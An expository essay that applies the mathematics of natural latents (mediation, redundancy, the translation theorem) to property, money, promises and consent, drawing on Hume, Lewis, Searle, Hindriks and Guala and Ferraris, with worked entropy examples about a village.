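# Money, property, promises and consent as natural latents of a community

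## What does it mean to call money or a promise a latent of a society?

A natural latent is a hidden variable in a model of the world. It accounts for everything that several parts of the world have in common, and any one of those parts is enough to work out its value. The temperature of a gas is the standard example, since a thermometer gives the same reading in any corner of the container. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) set out the mathematics of such variables to find out when two minds with different internal workings must still share a concept. Their examples come mostly from physics and statistics. Money, property, promises and consent are less tidy candidates, because they exist only where people keep up a shared practice.

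Everyone in a village treats a certain field as Ann's. Ben leads his cows around it, the miller pays Ann for the barley that grows there, and the tax clerk sends her the bill. A chemist could not tell from the soil that the field is hers. If she sells it to Ben this afternoon, the soil and the barley will be the same tonight, but tomorrow Ben will lead his cows across the field instead of around it. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that property does not lie "in any of the sensible qualities of the object", since those can stay the same while the property changes hands.

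### Two models that predict alike

Ben's detour, the miller's payment and the clerk's bill are *observables*, parts of the world that people can see directly. Ownership of the field is a *latent*, a variable that nobody sees but that a modeller includes to explain the observables. A *generative model* is a probabilistic recipe for producing data like the data observed. A simple one for the village would first pick a household to own the field, then pick each villager's behaviour with probabilities that depend on the owner.

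Other models might produce the same data. A rival modeller could leave out owners and keep an enormous table of which habits go with which, and the table might predict what Ben, the miller and the clerk do equally well. Ownership might therefore be an accident of one modeller's choice of model, so it is unclear in what sense it is a feature of the village.

Wentworth and Lorell credit the general form of this worry to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*. *Quine’s Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson 2022) reconstructs his thesis as the claim that every scientific theory has a rival that contradicts it but fits the same evidence. Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook would produce a book that contradicts the original on paper, but this doesn't count as a rival because only the labels have changed.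 Quine asked whether every theory has a rival that no relabelling, "however devious", could reconcile with it, and left the question open. Johannesson proved that every consistent theory does if it posits infinitely many theoretical entities and a computer could list its axioms. Quine had raised a related doubt about language, which *Quine’s indeterminacies* (2013) summarises. He argued that two manuals for translating a foreign language can both fit everything its speakers ever say and still match a given sentence with different sentences of ours.

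Johannesson's theorem is about theories in formal logic, not probabilistic models of a village, but statisticians have a version of the problem too. Factor analysis explains many measurements, such as scores on a battery of tests, by a few hidden factors. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, treats factor analysis as the minimal case of a generative neural network. Peeters finds that the factors' values remain partly indefinite even when the analyst knows the number of factors and has settled how to rotate them.

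Yet people do understand each other. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is far too little data to pick one meaning out of all the conceivable ones, so, as Wentworth and Lorell point out, a baby must have done nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before hearing the word. They also cite evidence that separately trained neural networks arrive at similar internal representations. Evidently some concepts do carry over from one mind to another, but a condition that guarantees this was missing.

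### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell's answer has two conditions. Write Λ for the latent and X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ for the observables.

*Mediation* means that the observables are independent of one another once the latent is known:

P[X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ] · … · P[Xₙ | Λ]

When a loaded die is rolled repeatedly, a long run of sixes makes another six more likely, but only because the run is evidence of how the die is loaded. Someone who already knows the loading learns nothing about the next roll from the earlier ones. In the village, Ben's detour is likewise evidence that the miller will pay Ann. If ownership mediates between the two, someone who already knows that Ann owns the field learns nothing more about the miller by watching Ben.

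*Redundancy* means that each observable alone is enough to work out the latent. In a photograph of a red bicycle, almost any small patch of the bicycle's frame is enough to tell its colour. Real cases seldom meet this condition perfectly, so it uses entropy to measure how much doubt about the latent remains.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If eight households are equally likely to own the field, the uncertainty is three bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are always enough to identify the owner. In general, a variable whose values have probabilities p has entropy −Σ p log₂ p. Uneven odds lower the entropy, so a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only about 0.08 bits. The conditional entropy H(Λ | X) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains, on average, after seeing X. It is zero when X fully determines Λ, and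 at 0.1 bits the best guess from X is wrong at most one time in twenty.

With that, redundancy reads:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

where ε is some small number of bits, and zero in the exact case. Mediation has an error of its own, also in bits. With two observables it is the amount of information that X₁ still carries about X₂ after Λ is known. A latent that meets both conditions, exactly or within a stated error, is a *natural latent*.

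Temperature shows the tension between the two conditions. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, two small chunks some distance apart each contain so many molecules that either one alone gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, which satisfies redundancy. The molecules also collide so chaotically that, once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk is of practically no help in predicting the other, which satisfies mediation. Whether the gas is above 50 °C is a less informative variable. Either chunk is enough to determine it, so redundancy holds, but mediation fails because a reading of 70 °C in one chunk still helps predict the other, even for someone who knows that both are above 50 °C. A complete record of every molecule in the space between the chunks satisfies mediation because it explains whatever they have in common, but it fails redundancy because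 nobody could reconstruct it from either chunk.

Many sets of observables have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that, in the exact case with two observables, a natural latent exists only if some question can be answered from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, always with the same answer, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that answer. Ownership looks promising by this test. We can answer "Whom does this person treat as the owner?" from either Ben's detour or the miller's ledger, and the answer is Ann both times. But the two men may be linked in some other way, for example as brothers, and people also make mistakes about who owns what.

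How the modeller divides the data into observables also matters. Wentworth and Lorell advise treating a thousand rolls of a die as two observables of five hundred rolls each, because a single roll is a poor guide to the die's loading and five hundred are a good one. Similarly, one sighting of Ben on a lane is weak evidence of anything, but a year of his comings and goings may be enough.

### Why a natural latent turns up in other models

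The central theorem concerns two latents, Λ and Λ′, over the same observables. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′.

Intuitively, mediation means that X₁ and X₂ share information only through Λ. Redundancy means that Λ′ can be recovered from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so the information in Λ′ is shared between them. That information must therefore be in Λ, and anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′.

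With errors, the result becomes a bound:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

For two observables, the bound follows in a few steps. The uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known has two parts, the part that observing X₁ would remove and the part that it would leave. The second part is at most the redundancy error, because X₁ alone leaves no more uncertainty than that about Λ′. The first part is at most the sum of two terms. One is the correlation between X₁ and X₂ that remains once Λ is known, which is limited by the mediation error. The other is what X₁ adds about Λ′ when X₂ is also known, which is limited by the redundancy error. The total uncertainty is therefore at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

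Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch almost always shows which side was the majority in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, for which either side has a real chance of being the majority. By the theorem, the bias then determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits. The true figure is at most half of that, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so one of the two redundancy terms is zero.

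A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so by the theorem every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant variable. It is therefore the smallest variable that explains what the observables share, and the largest that each observable reveals. In the die example from *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, the loading is the least anyone needs to know from the first thousand rolls to predict the second thousand, and the most anyone could calculate from either thousand alone. If two variables are both natural latents over the same observables, each determines the other, so they are the same variable apart from the errors.

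Wentworth and Lorell apply this to translation. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, but their models may otherwise differ. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses. This follows because Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's satisfies redundancy.

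Conversely, if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use, her latent must be natural. To prove this, suppose Bob takes X₁ itself as his latent, which in the village example could be the movements of the cows. X₁ counts as a mediator because, once it is known, nothing about it remains for X₂ to be correlated with. For the guarantee to cover this choice, Alice must be able to determine her latent from X₁ alone. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so she must be able to determine it from X₂ alone too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. The proof also needs the assumption that Alice's own latent mediates. Without it, she could pick a constant, such as "there is a village", which translates into every model but explains none of the correlation between X₁ and X₂.

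*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the theorem to an opaque model. Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of a loaded die. Bob predicts the same list with a large neural network whose internals are hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity in the network that mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred. That pattern must encode the die's bias, perhaps along with other things. If the researcher can also estimate the pattern from either hundred alone, the pattern and the bias are equivalent. The essay is more broadly concerned with human values. People care about friends and good-looking trees, which are latents in their models of the world, and an AI system meant to serve those values needs counterparts of those variables. Kept promises and respected property are surely among the latents people care about.

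The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the chosen observables. Small differences in these predictions can break it, though small errors in the two conditions do not. It establishes only that a translation exists, so the agents must still find out which of Bob's variables to look at and which word goes with which latent.

Redundancy as defined above is also a strict demand. A looser definition, the *stochastic* natural latent, requires only that each observable carry all the information about the latent that the two carry together, even if that leaves some doubt about the latent's value. An attempted proof in 2025 had a fatal flaw, but Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, proved that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one exists too, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer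 checks every step. Readers of the post have since reduced the factor to 96. Even that is large in practice, since a total error of 0.01 bits could grow to nearly a whole bit, which for a yes-or-no matter means complete ignorance.

Another extension suits societies better, because a society has many hidden variables and each involves different people. In a theory by Sam Eisenstat, a model contains many latents, and each belongs to its own subset of the observables. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* derives the agreement between natural latents as a special case of this theory.

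### Practices, statuses and markers

Ann's ownership of a field, unlike temperature, depends on other people's cooperation, and describing it takes a few more terms. A *practice* is the set of rules and expectations that a community shares, for instance about what counts as payment or as a promise. Philosophers disagree about what it means for a community to share them. A *status* is a particular fact that holds under a practice, such as the fact that this field is Ann's. A *marker* is something observable, such as a fence, that shows a status to people who know the practice. An *institutional concept* is a concept whose instances exist only because a practice exists. The table gives one case each for money, property, promises and consent.

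| Institutional concept | Practice | Status | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Sellers and the tax office accept certain notes in payment | This slip of paper is ten euros | The printed design of the note |
| Property | An owner may use a field, sell it and keep others off | This field is Ann's | A fence, or an entry in the land register |
| Promises | Someone who gives their word must keep it unless released | Ben owes Ann a day's work on Saturday | The words "I promise", or a handshake |
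| Consent | A surgeon may operate only if the patient agrees | This patient has agreed to this operation | A signature on a form |

Calling money or a promise a latent of a society means that a status explains the pattern in what many people do, and that their conduct and records are the observables. The practice connects a marker to a status, so someone can infer the status from the marker only if they already know the practice.

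*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* illustrates the role of such prior knowledge. The essay treats a customer in a foreign land and a bartender as idealised learners, each looking for the shortest program that reproduces its data. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink on someone's table and asks for one of those, the bartender points at a picture on the menu to check, and the right drink arrives. A single example is enough because both learners have sorted the drinks in the room by the same natural latents. According to the essay, however, structure this simple is hard to find in raw data, and the main reason to expect it is that each learner relies on background knowledge, but only what it expects the other to share. The customer and the bartender start with the same understanding of how ordering in a bar works, and ordering is itself a small institution that involves a price and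 a debt.

Suppose, then, that the villagers mark their fields with painted posts, and that a newcomer knows only that a certain field belongs to Ann or to Ben, with even odds. Red might be the colour of Ann's family and blue of Ben's, or the reverse, again with even odds. Write K for the colour code, which here stands for the practice. A villager needs to see one post:

H(Λ | Xᵢ, K) = 0 bits

The newcomer sees a red post and is no wiser about the owner than before:

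H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 1 bit

Forty more red posts around the same field will not help. The newcomer can see that they all match, and could model the posts very well with the field's colour as the latent, without knowing who owns the field. Watching who harvests the barley might reveal the owner, but the newcomer would also have to know whether people in this village rent land to one another.

An observer can therefore infer Ann's ownership from the conduct of dozens of people, and perhaps from any one of them, but must first know the practice. A villager knows it as a *participant*, someone who uses the practice to guide and judge conduct. An *outside modeller*, whether a person or an AI system, predicts what the villagers do without taking part. Is Ann's ownership of the field a natural latent for the participant, the outside modeller, both or neither?

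## What is it that the members of a community share?

To test whether Ann's ownership of her field is a natural latent, we first need to know which variable to test. Ben, the miller and the tax clerk act consistently with one another without conferring, so they must share something. It could be a belief each of them holds, a pattern in their behaviour, or an entry in the land register they all rely on. Philosophers and economists have defended each of these answers.

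### Agreement without a meeting

Most communities never held a meeting to agree on practices such as respecting one another's fields, and an agreement could not be the original source of every practice. Thomas Hobbes traced government back to a contract, but Hume objected that making contracts is itself a practice, which people would already need to have. Language raises the same difficulty. Bertrand Russell remarked that we can hardly imagine elders who cannot yet speak holding a parliament to settle on the word "cow".

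Hume's alternative was *convention*, which he described as "a sense of common interest" that each person feels and also notices in others. Two men in a boat row in time without speaking, because neither will get anywhere unless both row. Hume thought property began in the same way, as people learned that each gains by leaving the others' goods alone so long as the others do likewise. He gave similar accounts of money and promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that each participant believes the others follow the convention, and that this belief gives each a reason to follow it too. The variable behind the villagers' conduct would then be a state of mind they all have.

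The American philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into a definition in *Convention* (1969). He used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Suppose Ann and Ben drive their carts towards each other on a narrow lane. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

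| | Ben keeps left | Ben keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both keep left, neither can do better by switching alone. Game theorists call such a combination a *Nash equilibrium*. Both keeping right is another, and the table gives no reason to prefer either. But the villagers meet on lanes every day, and once they have settled into keeping left, they have good reason to continue.

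By Lewis's definition, a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention if, whenever the situation arises:

1. everyone follows the regularity;
2. everyone expects the others to follow it;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. if all but perhaps one person follow it, everyone would rather that the last person did too;
5. some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have met clause 4 just as well.

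These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Keeping left meets every clause. A driver who keeps left wants oncoming drivers to keep left too (clause 4), and keeping right would have worked equally well (clause 5). Eating and sleeping are also regular, but they are not conventions, because people have no alternative.

Lewis thus identifies a convention with a pattern of behaviour, though he needs expectations and preferences to keep the pattern going. Smit (2016), in *An alternative to the Lewisian view of conventions*, objects that we would ordinarily say the villagers keep left because of the convention, and a pattern cannot explain itself. Smit proposes that a convention is a rule, such as "keep left", that people are disposed to follow in order to coordinate. In a community of a hundred people who live on a large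 piece of land and rarely drive, five might misremember the rule and start to keep right. When they meet someone on the left, they assume that the other driver has got it wrong. Lewis would have to say that the convention has weakened, or that fewer people now have it. Smit thinks that all hundred still share one convention, which five of them are breaking by mistake.

The objection matters here because a latent has to explain the observables. A complete record of everyone's driving would fail redundancy, just as the record of every molecule in the gas did. The rule comes much closer to satisfying it. If an observer starts with even odds on "keep left" and "keep right", and each driver independently has a 5 per cent chance of misremembering, seeing one driver cuts the observer's uncertainty about the rule from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits.

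Lewis considered defining conventions as rules but decided against it because people call too many different things rules. He could also have answered that past behaviour explains present behaviour. The villagers saw one another keep left last year, so they expect it this year and act accordingly. In that case the expectation explains the behaviour and, like Smit's rule, underlies it.

The villagers may not need to understand all of this. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe, as part of their religion, that theirs is the only possible language. They would not meet Lewis's requirement that everyone know of an alternative, yet their words would be as conventional as ours.

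### Two herders and a signal

Deciding who gets which field is harder than deciding which lane to drive in, because two people may want the same field. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) models property with a game about a single piece of land. Suppose two herders, Ann and Ben, arrive at the same patch of unclaimed grass.

| | Ben grazes | Ben stays away |
|---|---|---|
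| Ann grazes | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Ann stays away | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both graze, they fight and get nothing. If only one grazes, that herder gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both stay away, they avoid a fight but waste the grass. The game again has two Nash equilibria, one in which only Ann grazes and one in which only Ben does, but now each herder prefers a different one.

Suppose Ann and Ben each privately toss a coin to decide whether to graze. They fight a quarter of the time, the grass goes to waste another quarter, and each gets 1 on average, which is no more than they would get by always staying away. Guala and Hindriks (2014), in *A Unified Social Ontology*, compare this with a single toss that both can see. If Ann grazes on heads and Ben grazes on tails, they never fight or waste the grass, and each averages 1.5. Neither gains by breaking this rule. If Ben grazes on heads, he gets 0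 instead of 1, and if he stays away on tails, he gets 1 instead of 2.

Robert Aumann, a mathematician and economist, introduced the idea of a *correlated equilibrium* in the 1970s for arrangements of this kind. Each player's action depends on a signal from outside the game, and nobody can gain by departing from the arrangement while the others follow it. The herders can do this without a coin by letting whoever reached the grass first have it. If each is first half the time, they again average 1.5.

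The members of a community share the public signal that coordinates their actions. If each herder decides by a private coin flip, someone who sees Ann grazing learns nothing about Ben. When the herders instead go by who came first, someone who sees Ann grazing knows that Ben is staying away, so her action carries one bit of information about his. That information all comes from the order of arrival, because an observer who already knows that Ann came first can predict both actions and learns nothing more about Ben by watching her. Mediation therefore holds exactly. Redundancy does too, because anyone who knows the rule can tell from either herder's action who came first. So the order of arrival is a natural latent with no error in this example.

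But the arrangement fails clause 4 of Lewis's definition. When Ben comes second, he gets 1 by staying away whether or not Ann uses the grass, so he has no reason to care whether she follows the rule. The economist Robert Sugden studied similar games in the 1980s and still counted property as a convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repairing the definition takes little more than dropping clause 4.

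Almost any public fact could serve as the signal. In a fable by Guala and Hindriks, two peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka, graze their cattle on opposite banks of a river. When the river dries up, the cattle could easily cross, but each people keeps to its own side because everyone treats the dry riverbed as a border. They could in principle have used the weather or the day of the week as the signal, but the riverbed had the advantage that everyone was already used to stopping there.

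An outsider would describe such an arrangement as a regularity that nobody gains by breaking, while a herder would describe it as an instruction to graze on one side and not on the other. Hindriks and Guala argue that both descriptions are right. They define institutions as *rules in equilibrium*, meaning rules that people can put into words or other symbols and that each person has reason to follow as long as the others do. Writing a rule down is not enough to make it an institution. They mention a French law of 1799 against women wearing trousers, which everyone had long forgotten, and American highways with a limit of 65 miles per hour, where drivers and police treat about 75 as the real limit.

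The requirement of words or symbols excludes other animals. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where they mate, and the male already in a patch nearly always drives off an intruder. This is a correlated equilibrium with first occupancy as the signal. Hindriks and Guala do not count it as an institution, because the butterflies cannot represent the rule or invent another one. Sugden replies in *On ‘common-sense ontology’* that people and other animals can both arrive at conventions just by learning which behaviour brings rewards. He sees no reason why a scientific theory should respect our intuitions about which conventions are institutions. In *Understanding institutions* (2015), their reply to critics, Hindriks and Guala accept that no sharp line separates simple rules of precedence from property, marriage and money.

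Whether or not butterflies have institutions, a biologist can predict what both males will do by knowing which of them arrived first, although neither has a concept of ownership. So a variable can explain a community's behaviour even if its members don't have it in mind.

### Where rights come in

Ann grazes her field and Ben stays away, but she is also entitled to graze it, and he would wrong her by trespassing. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued that Lewis had left such rights and duties out of his account of conventions. Her example is a circle of friends in which people ought to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, although hardly anyone still does. Lewis had already argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people who know that others expect and want them to conform usually ought to, and will meet with reproach or distrust if they don't. Gilbert answered that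 a tendency is not enough, since a population could follow a convention in Lewis's sense without anybody thinking that they should.

John Searle, another American philosopher, built a theory around entitlements. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he proposed that institutions consist of rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, certain printed bills (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C), and squirrel pelts counted as money in medieval Finland. Rules of this form create new possibilities, as the rules of chess make checkmate possible, whereas a rule such as "drive on the right" regulates something people could do anyway. *Status functions and institutional facts* (Searle 2015) contrasts a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, with a twenty-dollar bill, which pays for things only because people collectively accept it as money. That acceptance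 brings *deontic powers*, Searle's term for rights, duties, permissions and the like, which give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want.

Like Hume, Searle therefore places what the members share in their minds. But he takes it to be the acceptance of a rule, which may not be in everyone's interest, whereas Hume takes it to be a sense of common interest.

Hindriks and Guala think Searle's rules are ordinary rules with a name added. They start from the rule that whoever first occupies a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use, and use the word "property" to split it in two. The *base rule* is that land becomes the property of whoever first occupies it, and the *status rule* is that if land is someone's property, she has the right to its exclusive use. Joining the two rules again removes the word without changing what anyone may do. The word is still useful, because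 real owners may also plough their land, rent it out or sell it, and "property" saves listing these rights every time. Hindriks and Guala compare such words to the theoretical terms of a science. "Property" names whatever connects the ways of acquiring land to the things an owner may do with it, which comes close to calling property a latent.

Searle replies that this equilibrium account of property assumes the right it is meant to explain. The herders' strategies are instructions to graze if they came first and stay away if they did not. But an owner is not instructed to use her land, and Searle argues that no set of instructions amounts to a right. Equilibrium also seems the wrong kind of reason for keeping a promise, because Searle's obligation to keep his promises does not lapse when other people break theirs. He also doubts that any real system of property is based on first occupation,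 a rule he thinks is better suited to seats on a bus. The closest American case he can think of is the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave settlers 160 acres if they lived on the land and farmed it for five years, but the federal government imposed that rule.

The last complaint is the weakest, since Hindriks and Guala offer first occupation only as a toy example and could replace it with purchase or inheritance. The complaint about rights needs a fuller reply. Guala and Hindriks treat a permission as the absence of a prohibition, and represent a prohibition as a penalty for violating it. Suppose two neighbours each get 2 if both maintain the ditch between their fields, but either could get 3 by leaving the work to the other. A penalty of more than 1 for shirking removes the temptation. Guala and Hindriks take no position on whether the penalty comes from conscience, other people's resentment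 or the courts.

Searle would surely regard a penalty as a poor substitute for a duty, but the two may be equivalent for prediction. Suppose one modeller describes Ann's rights, another describes the penalties for trespass, and they predict the same conduct. If both descriptions are natural latents over that conduct, each determines the other. We can't tell from the theorem whether describing the penalties leaves out something that Ann and Ben care about.

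The dispute affects where a modeller should look for evidence. Ann may leave her field idle, so her conduct can be a poor guide to whether it is hers. Ben's detour around it and the neighbours' anger when someone else's cows get in are better evidence.

### Acts on record

Searle's theory relies heavily on collective acceptance, and the philosopher Maurizio Ferraris doubts that anyone has made clear what that is. Nobody can produce a banknote just by drawing one, so something must distinguish the pieces of paper that become money from those that don't. Debts are also a problem for the theory, because there may be no physical object X that counts as the debt. And a recession can be under way without anyone knowing about it, let alone accepting it.

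Ferraris holds instead that a social object is a recorded act. The act must involve at least two people, and the record may be on paper, in a computer file or in the memories of those involved. On this view, a debt exists because someone borrowed money and a written note or a memory of the loan remains. If a wedding were in no register and nobody remembered it, it would be hard to maintain that anyone was married.

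Barry Smith, a philosopher who has developed a related theory of documents, points out that Ferraris's formula cannot be literally true. It would make the US Constitution a collection of ink marks on parchment, and including every printed and digital copy would hardly solve the problem. The weaker claim that a status needs records to outlast the act that created it avoids this objection. Records then work as markers. The copies of the Constitution differ in ink, paper and age, but anyone can recover the same text from each, so the text is a better candidate for the latent than any copy or collection of copies. To know what the text permits, a reader must also know how courts and officials apply it.

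Ferraris's view is closer to Searle's than it first appears, because Ferraris counts memories as records. His theory places ownership in records, so in a village without writing, it places ownership in people's minds.

### One practice, many statuses

Some of this disagreement comes from the theories answering different questions. One can ask why first occupation gives anyone a claim to land, or whose land this is. Searle insists that any theory must begin by separating the institution of private property from the fact that a particular car is his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) separates what sets up a social category from what it takes to belong to it. On this distinction, a status is a particular case of belonging.

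The herders show why the practice and a status have to be separate variables. In a few animal species the latecomer wins, so imagine an observer who does not know whether Ann and Ben favour the first-comer or the latecomer. Write K for the rule in force, F for who arrived first at a given patch of grass, and S for who has the use of that patch. S depends on both of the others:

S = f(K, F)

If Ann came first, one rule gives her the use of the patch and the other gives it to Ben. An observer who knows F but not K is therefore in the same position as the newcomer in front of a red post.

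In this simple case, whether K or S is the latent depends on how the modeller divides up the data. If the observables are what Ann does and what Ben does at one patch, their actions fit together because of S, and an observer can infer S from either action. The status is therefore a natural latent across the people at that patch. Suppose instead that each observable is a complete encounter, including who arrived first and who grazed, and the modeller compares many patches. If the order of arrival at one patch has no bearing on the order at another, the encounters have only the rule in common. An observer can infer K from any one encounter, and after that, one encounter doesn't help predict another, so the practice is a natural latent across patches.

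A villager who already knows the rule has no uncertainty about K, so K has no correlations left to explain. Villagers can take K for granted and think only about whose field is whose.

The practice and the statuses can also change separately. When Ann sells her field to Ben, the field's status changes but the practice doesn't. If the village stops deciding ownership by first occupation and instead uses a register of the present holders, the practice changes but every field stays with the same household.

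The theories offer different candidates for each variable:

| Theory | Where the shared thing is | The practice | Ann's ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Minds | A common sense that everyone gains if possessions are secure | A shared readiness to leave this field to Ann |
| Lewis | Behaviour, with expectations behind it | People regularly keep off one another's fields | People regularly keep off this one |
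| Searle | Minds | A collectively accepted rule about what counts as property | This field counts as Ann's, which gives her rights |
| Hindriks and Guala | Behaviour, and the rules that people use to represent it | A rule that each person has reason to follow if others do | The signal at this field, such as Ann's having come first |
| Ferraris | Records, including memories | Recorded acts that lay down rules, such as a statute | The record of how Ann acquired the field |

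Lewis was mainly explaining practices, while Ferraris's best examples are particular debts and marriages. Both could be right about the same village, which might maintain its rules through habit and expectation and its statuses through a register.

The theories disagree about who owns something when habit and register conflict. Suppose that the register lists a field as Ann's, but everyone in the village has treated it as Ben's for thirty years. Lewis's approach favours Ben and Ferraris's favours Ann. Searle would ask which rule the villagers accept, since some legal systems give land to a long-standing occupant and others follow the register. A modeller would not find a single owner that both the register and the villagers' conduct reveal.

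## Do these concepts meet the conditions inside one community?

Most villages are more consistent than that, so suppose that everyone follows the same practice, and that the register and the villagers' habits name the same owner for every field. People will still make mistakes. The miller might pay the wrong household, or the tax clerk might misread a name. Exact redundancy requires each person's behavior to reveal the owner with certainty, so even occasional mistakes violate it.

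### Two villagers who make mistakes

The village is imaginary, and so are its error rates. A field belongs to Ann or to Ben with even odds, so its owner is one fair bit, S. The miller pays one of them for the barley (X₁) and the clerk sends one of them the tax bill (X₂). Each man picks the right person except with probability a, and one man's mistakes have no connection with the other's. If a is 5.28 per cent, the two men agree nine times in ten:

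P(X₁ = X₂) = (1 − a)² + a² = 0.897 + 0.003 = 0.900

Write h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no matter whose chances are p and 1 − p. Before seeing anything, a modeller has 1 bit of uncertainty about whom the clerk will bill. After seeing whom the miller pays, the modeller expects the clerk to pick the same person nine times in ten, which leaves h(0.1) = 0.469 bits. The reduction is the *mutual information* between the two men's actions, the amount that either action reveals about the other:

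I(X₁; X₂) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

Once a modeller knows the owner, only the men's unconnected mistakes remain, so ownership explains all of it and the mediation error is zero. But ownership carries more than 0.531 bits about what the two men do. Their actions together have an entropy of 1 + 0.469 = 1.469 bits. For someone who knows the owner, each man's action has only the entropy of his own mistakes, h(0.0528) = 0.298 bits. The difference is what ownership reveals about the pair:

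I(S; X₁, X₂) = 1.469 − 2 × 0.298 = 0.873 bits

The information theorist Aaron Wyner proved in 1975 that a complete explanation of the agreement in a pair like this must contain at least 0.873 bits, even though the agreement itself is only 0.531 bits. Some of the difference arises because, when the two men disagree, the owner's name shows which of them made a mistake, and neither man's conduct could show that.

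Redundancy fares worse than mediation. The miller's payment leaves the modeller with

H(S | X₁) = h(0.0528) ≈ 0.30 bits

of uncertainty about the owner, and the clerk's bill leaves the same amount. To judge whether 0.30 bits is a lot, it helps to have some rivals for comparison. Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, point out that every pair of observables comes with a few ready-made latents, however little sense they make. One is a constant, which explains nothing. Another simply copies one of the observables.

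| Latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty left by the miller | Uncertainty left by the clerk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the field | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.596 |
| Whom the miller pays | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |

Ownership has the largest total error of the latents compared, and does best only if we compare each latent's largest single error. The translation guarantee is correspondingly weak. It ensures only that another modeller's mediating latent would leave at most 0.596 bits (twice 0.298) of uncertainty about the owner, out of a total of one bit. With two fallible villagers, then, we have little reason to expect that a second modeller would have to represent ownership at all.

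Ownership does better under the looser, stochastic standard, which counts only what the clerk's bill would add about the owner for someone who has already seen the miller's payment. That is 0.873 − 0.702 = 0.171 bits, since the miller's payment alone reveals 0.702, and the total for both men is 0.342. Alfred and Jeremy, who were studying the gap between the two standards, found the fatal flaw in the 2025 proof after about twenty hours of working through it. One step was meant to increase the error by a small multiple but could increase it without limit. They then searched numerically over pairs of yes-or-no variables, and the best strict latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

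Nobody knows the smallest factor that works for every pair of observables, but a computer-checked proof shows it is at least 1.948. Lorell's theorem would be false if it required the strict latent to mediate exactly as well as the stochastic one. For the miller and the clerk, even the improved factor of 96 would allow 33 bits of error about a one-bit fact, so the table is a much better guide than the theorem.

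### Reading a crowd

The obvious remedy is to watch more people and pool their conduct, as Wentworth and Lorell pool die rolls. The error bound gets worse as the number of separate observables grows, so a few large groups serve better than many individuals. Let the villagers be more careless than before, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and treat a group of 25 as a single observable. The majority of the group is wrong only if at least 13 people slip over the same field:

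P(majority wrong) = Σ C(25, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 13 to 25

There are 5,200,300 ways to choose which 13 people slip, and each has a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the first term is 1.47 × 10⁻⁷. The remaining terms bring the sum to 1.62 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1.6 errors in ten million.

| Villagers in the group | Chance that the majority is wrong | Uncertainty left about the owner (bits) |
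|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.469 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.184 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.071 |
| 9 | 0.089% | 0.010 |
| 25 | 0.000016% | 0.000004 |

With two groups of 25, the bound in the translation guarantee falls from more than half a bit to less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit. The rival variable from the earlier table is also no longer a distinct alternative, because "whom most of the first group treat as the owner" and "who owns the field" are now practically the same variable. Engineers protect a message on a noisy line in the same way, by sending each bit many times and taking the majority value.

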